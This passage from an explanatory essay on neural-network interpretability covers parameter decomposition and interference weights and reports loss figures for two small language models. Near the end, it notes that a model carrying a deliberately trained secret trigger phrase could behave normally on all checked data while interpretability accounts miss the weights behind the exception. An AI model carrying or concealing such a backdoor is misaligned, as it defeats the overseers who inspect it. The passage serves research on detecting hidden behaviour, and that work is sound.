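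A successor called stochastic parameter decomposition splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, which take far less memory. Each piece has the form uvᵀ, so it reads the activations along one direction v and writes along one direction u. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) developed the method further and applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. An auxiliary network estimates how important each piece is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 0 should be removable, wholly or partly, in any combination with other unimportant pieces.

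The last condition excludes a trivial solution in which every training example has its own component, chosen to give the right output on that example alone. Used one at a time, these components would reproduce the network's outputs perfectly, but they would just be a lookup table and would explain nothing about how the network works. The condition excludes them because switching some of the supposedly unneeded components back on would make the outputs wrong.

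The decomposition had room for 38,912 pieces but used about 10,000, of which an average of 205 mattered for any one token. The table compares versions of the decomposed model by their loss on new text. The last column gives the fraction of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Pieces in use | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
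| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Less important pieces reduced by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

About 2% of the pieces in use therefore give much of the model's performance on each token, but the last row shows how much is still missing. Some pieces have clear roles. One pair, for example, directs attention to recent tokens in several attention heads at once, so an account that treats each head as a separate part would miss what these heads share.

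The decomposition fails a stricter version of its own test. The researchers used gradient steps to search for the combination of unimportant pieces whose removal does the most damage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original outputs was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80, and 40 after 320. By comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a loss of 10.8. Removing the worst combination of pieces that the method labels unimportant can therefore change the outputs greatly.

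Small effects can add up to such a failure. Suppose 1,000 unimportant pieces each shift an output by 0.001, half of them up and half down. Removing them all changes nothing, and removing a random selection typically changes the output by about 0.016. Removing only those that raise the output lowers it by 0.5.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because the search can exploit random noise in circuits that are otherwise idle. They suggest that a decomposition should withstand the removals a researcher would realistically make, though they think much greater robustness is achievable. This standard is reasonable for editing a model but less reassuring for someone who wants to combine accounts of single inputs into an account of the whole network. They are unsure whether their decomposition is robust enough for that.

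The settings do not seem to determine the number of pieces in use. When the researchers varied the number available from half to four times that of the main run, between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces were active at least once per million tokens. By contrast, transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate an MLP layer with a large set of features, used more features whenever more were available.

The pieces may not be unique even when their number is stable. In the two-pixel function with x₂ = x₁, one can split the weights (11, −9) into (2, 0) + (9, −9) or into (1, 1) + (10, −10). In both splits, the first piece gives the correct output and the second adds nothing to the output on the data, so one can remove any fraction of the second piece. The freedom in the weights therefore leaves the split undetermined too, and choosing one requires a further rule, such as a preference for smaller pieces.

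### Sorting the connections of a tiny transformer

In the Anthropic study *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) examined which internal connections matter in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. They used a transcoder to express its MLP as 4,096 features, then multiplied the matrices along each path to find the direct effect of every token, position and feature on every other part. This gave about 331 million connections, which they call virtual weights.

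Some virtual weights make no sense. In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN", but the largest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training set, so the connection can only worsen the model's predictions on that set. Turner and colleagues call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

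Such connections arise because all the virtual weights have to pass through a space of only 256 dimensions. Suppose a network represents three tokens by vectors of length 1 in a plane, and each token should connect to itself but not to the others. That would require three mutually perpendicular vectors, which a plane can't contain. If the vectors point 120° apart, each has a connection of 1 to itself and an unwanted connection, or interference, of −½ to each of the others.

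An interference weight therefore differs from a free direction. Removing one virtual weight from the description is easy, but no change to the original weights removes only that one, because every change to a token's vector alters many connections.

Turner and colleagues sorted the virtual weights by two measures. Effectiveness estimates how much removing a connection would change the output probabilities, and helpfulness is how much removing it raises the loss. The size of a connection predicted neither measure well. For "utions", effectiveness was about a thousand times lower than for the most effective connections from "IN".

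Large connections can be misleading, as they are for a feature that responds to line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive direct inputs came from positions in the text, but an opposite input through attention cancelled them almost exactly, leaving a nearly constant sum. An account of this feature based on its large position weights would fail the invariance test, because raising one input and lowering the other could leave the feature unchanged. In the effective connections, attention signals that the text is code, and negative weights stop the feature from responding to other white space.

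Removing the least effective 70% of the connections raised the loss by only 0.01, but the remaining description was still huge. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, 47.6% were helpful on average. If this holds for the whole model, any short list would leave out some helpful connections. About 2.4% of the connections in the sample accounted for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% accounted for 99%. But 2.4% of 331 million connections is nearly eight million, more than twice the number of weights in the original model. Turner and colleagues conclude that a better set of features would help more than a better filter.

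### Inputs outside the data

The main objection to all these methods is that a direction that is free on the chosen data may control what the network does on other inputs. The linear formula for the tanh unit is accurate for inputs between −1 and 1, but at x = 20 it gives 20, while the unit gives 9.6. Discarding such a direction can hide the behavior an interpreter most wants to find. If a language model behaves normally except when a prompt contains a secret phrase, the weights behind the exception may have no effect on any dataset without the phrase. An account that ignores free directions would then omit those weights and still describe the model accurately on all the data anyone had checked.

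Bushnaq and colleagues point out that weight decay leads networks to ignore kinds of variation absent from their training data. This is only a partial reply, because a researcher's dataset may be narrower than the training data. Suppose training included the input (1, 0) with the target 3 and left the two-pixel function with the weights (3, −1). A researcher whose images all have equal pixels would find one free direction and report that the output is 2x₁, even though training fixed both weights and the output on (1, 0) is 3. The same problem can arise with a secret phrase that someone deliberately trained into a model. The point about weight decay also doesn't apply to networks trained without it, such as Turner and colleagues' transformer.

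A more direct reply is to use broader data, which leave fewer directions free and make the account more complete but also longer. The researcher also has to know which inputs to include, and because the behavioural loss is an average, changes on rare inputs may barely affect it. Detecting a change of 1 in the output for one input in a million takes a tolerance of about 10⁻⁶. Tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 10⁻⁶ could multiply the number of fixed combinations by up to ten thousand if their eigenvalues follow the 1/i pattern that Meterez and colleagues found. Giving rare inputs more weight in the average lengthens the account less, but is only possible for inputs that someone has already found.

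Interventions can reveal a hidden dependence without the input that would normally trigger it. Researchers can change activations directly, or move the weights along a supposedly free direction and search for inputs on which the output changes. The result depends on how thorough the search is, as the difference between 20 and 320 steps showed for the 67-million-weight model. Interventions can also put the network into states that no real input would produce, and researchers then have to decide which of the resulting changes matter.

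Researchers can also give accounts at several tolerances. In Turner and colleagues' transformer, keeping 55% of the virtual weights raised the loss by 0.00015, keeping 30% raised it by 0.011, and keeping 15% raised it by 0.070. A reader can then see which parts of an account appear at every tolerance and which appear only when small effects count. However, this approach doesn't give a single account, and the most detailed version may be too long for anyone to read.

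Parameter decomposition has an advantage here because its components add up to the original weights, so whatever the account leaves out can still be inspected. Searching that remainder is still a large task. In the 67-million-weight model, the researchers counted a piece as in use only if its average importance was above one in a million, and about 29,000 of the 38,912 pieces fell below this threshold. Most were probably spare capacity, but a piece that was essential for one token in ten million would also fall below the threshold.
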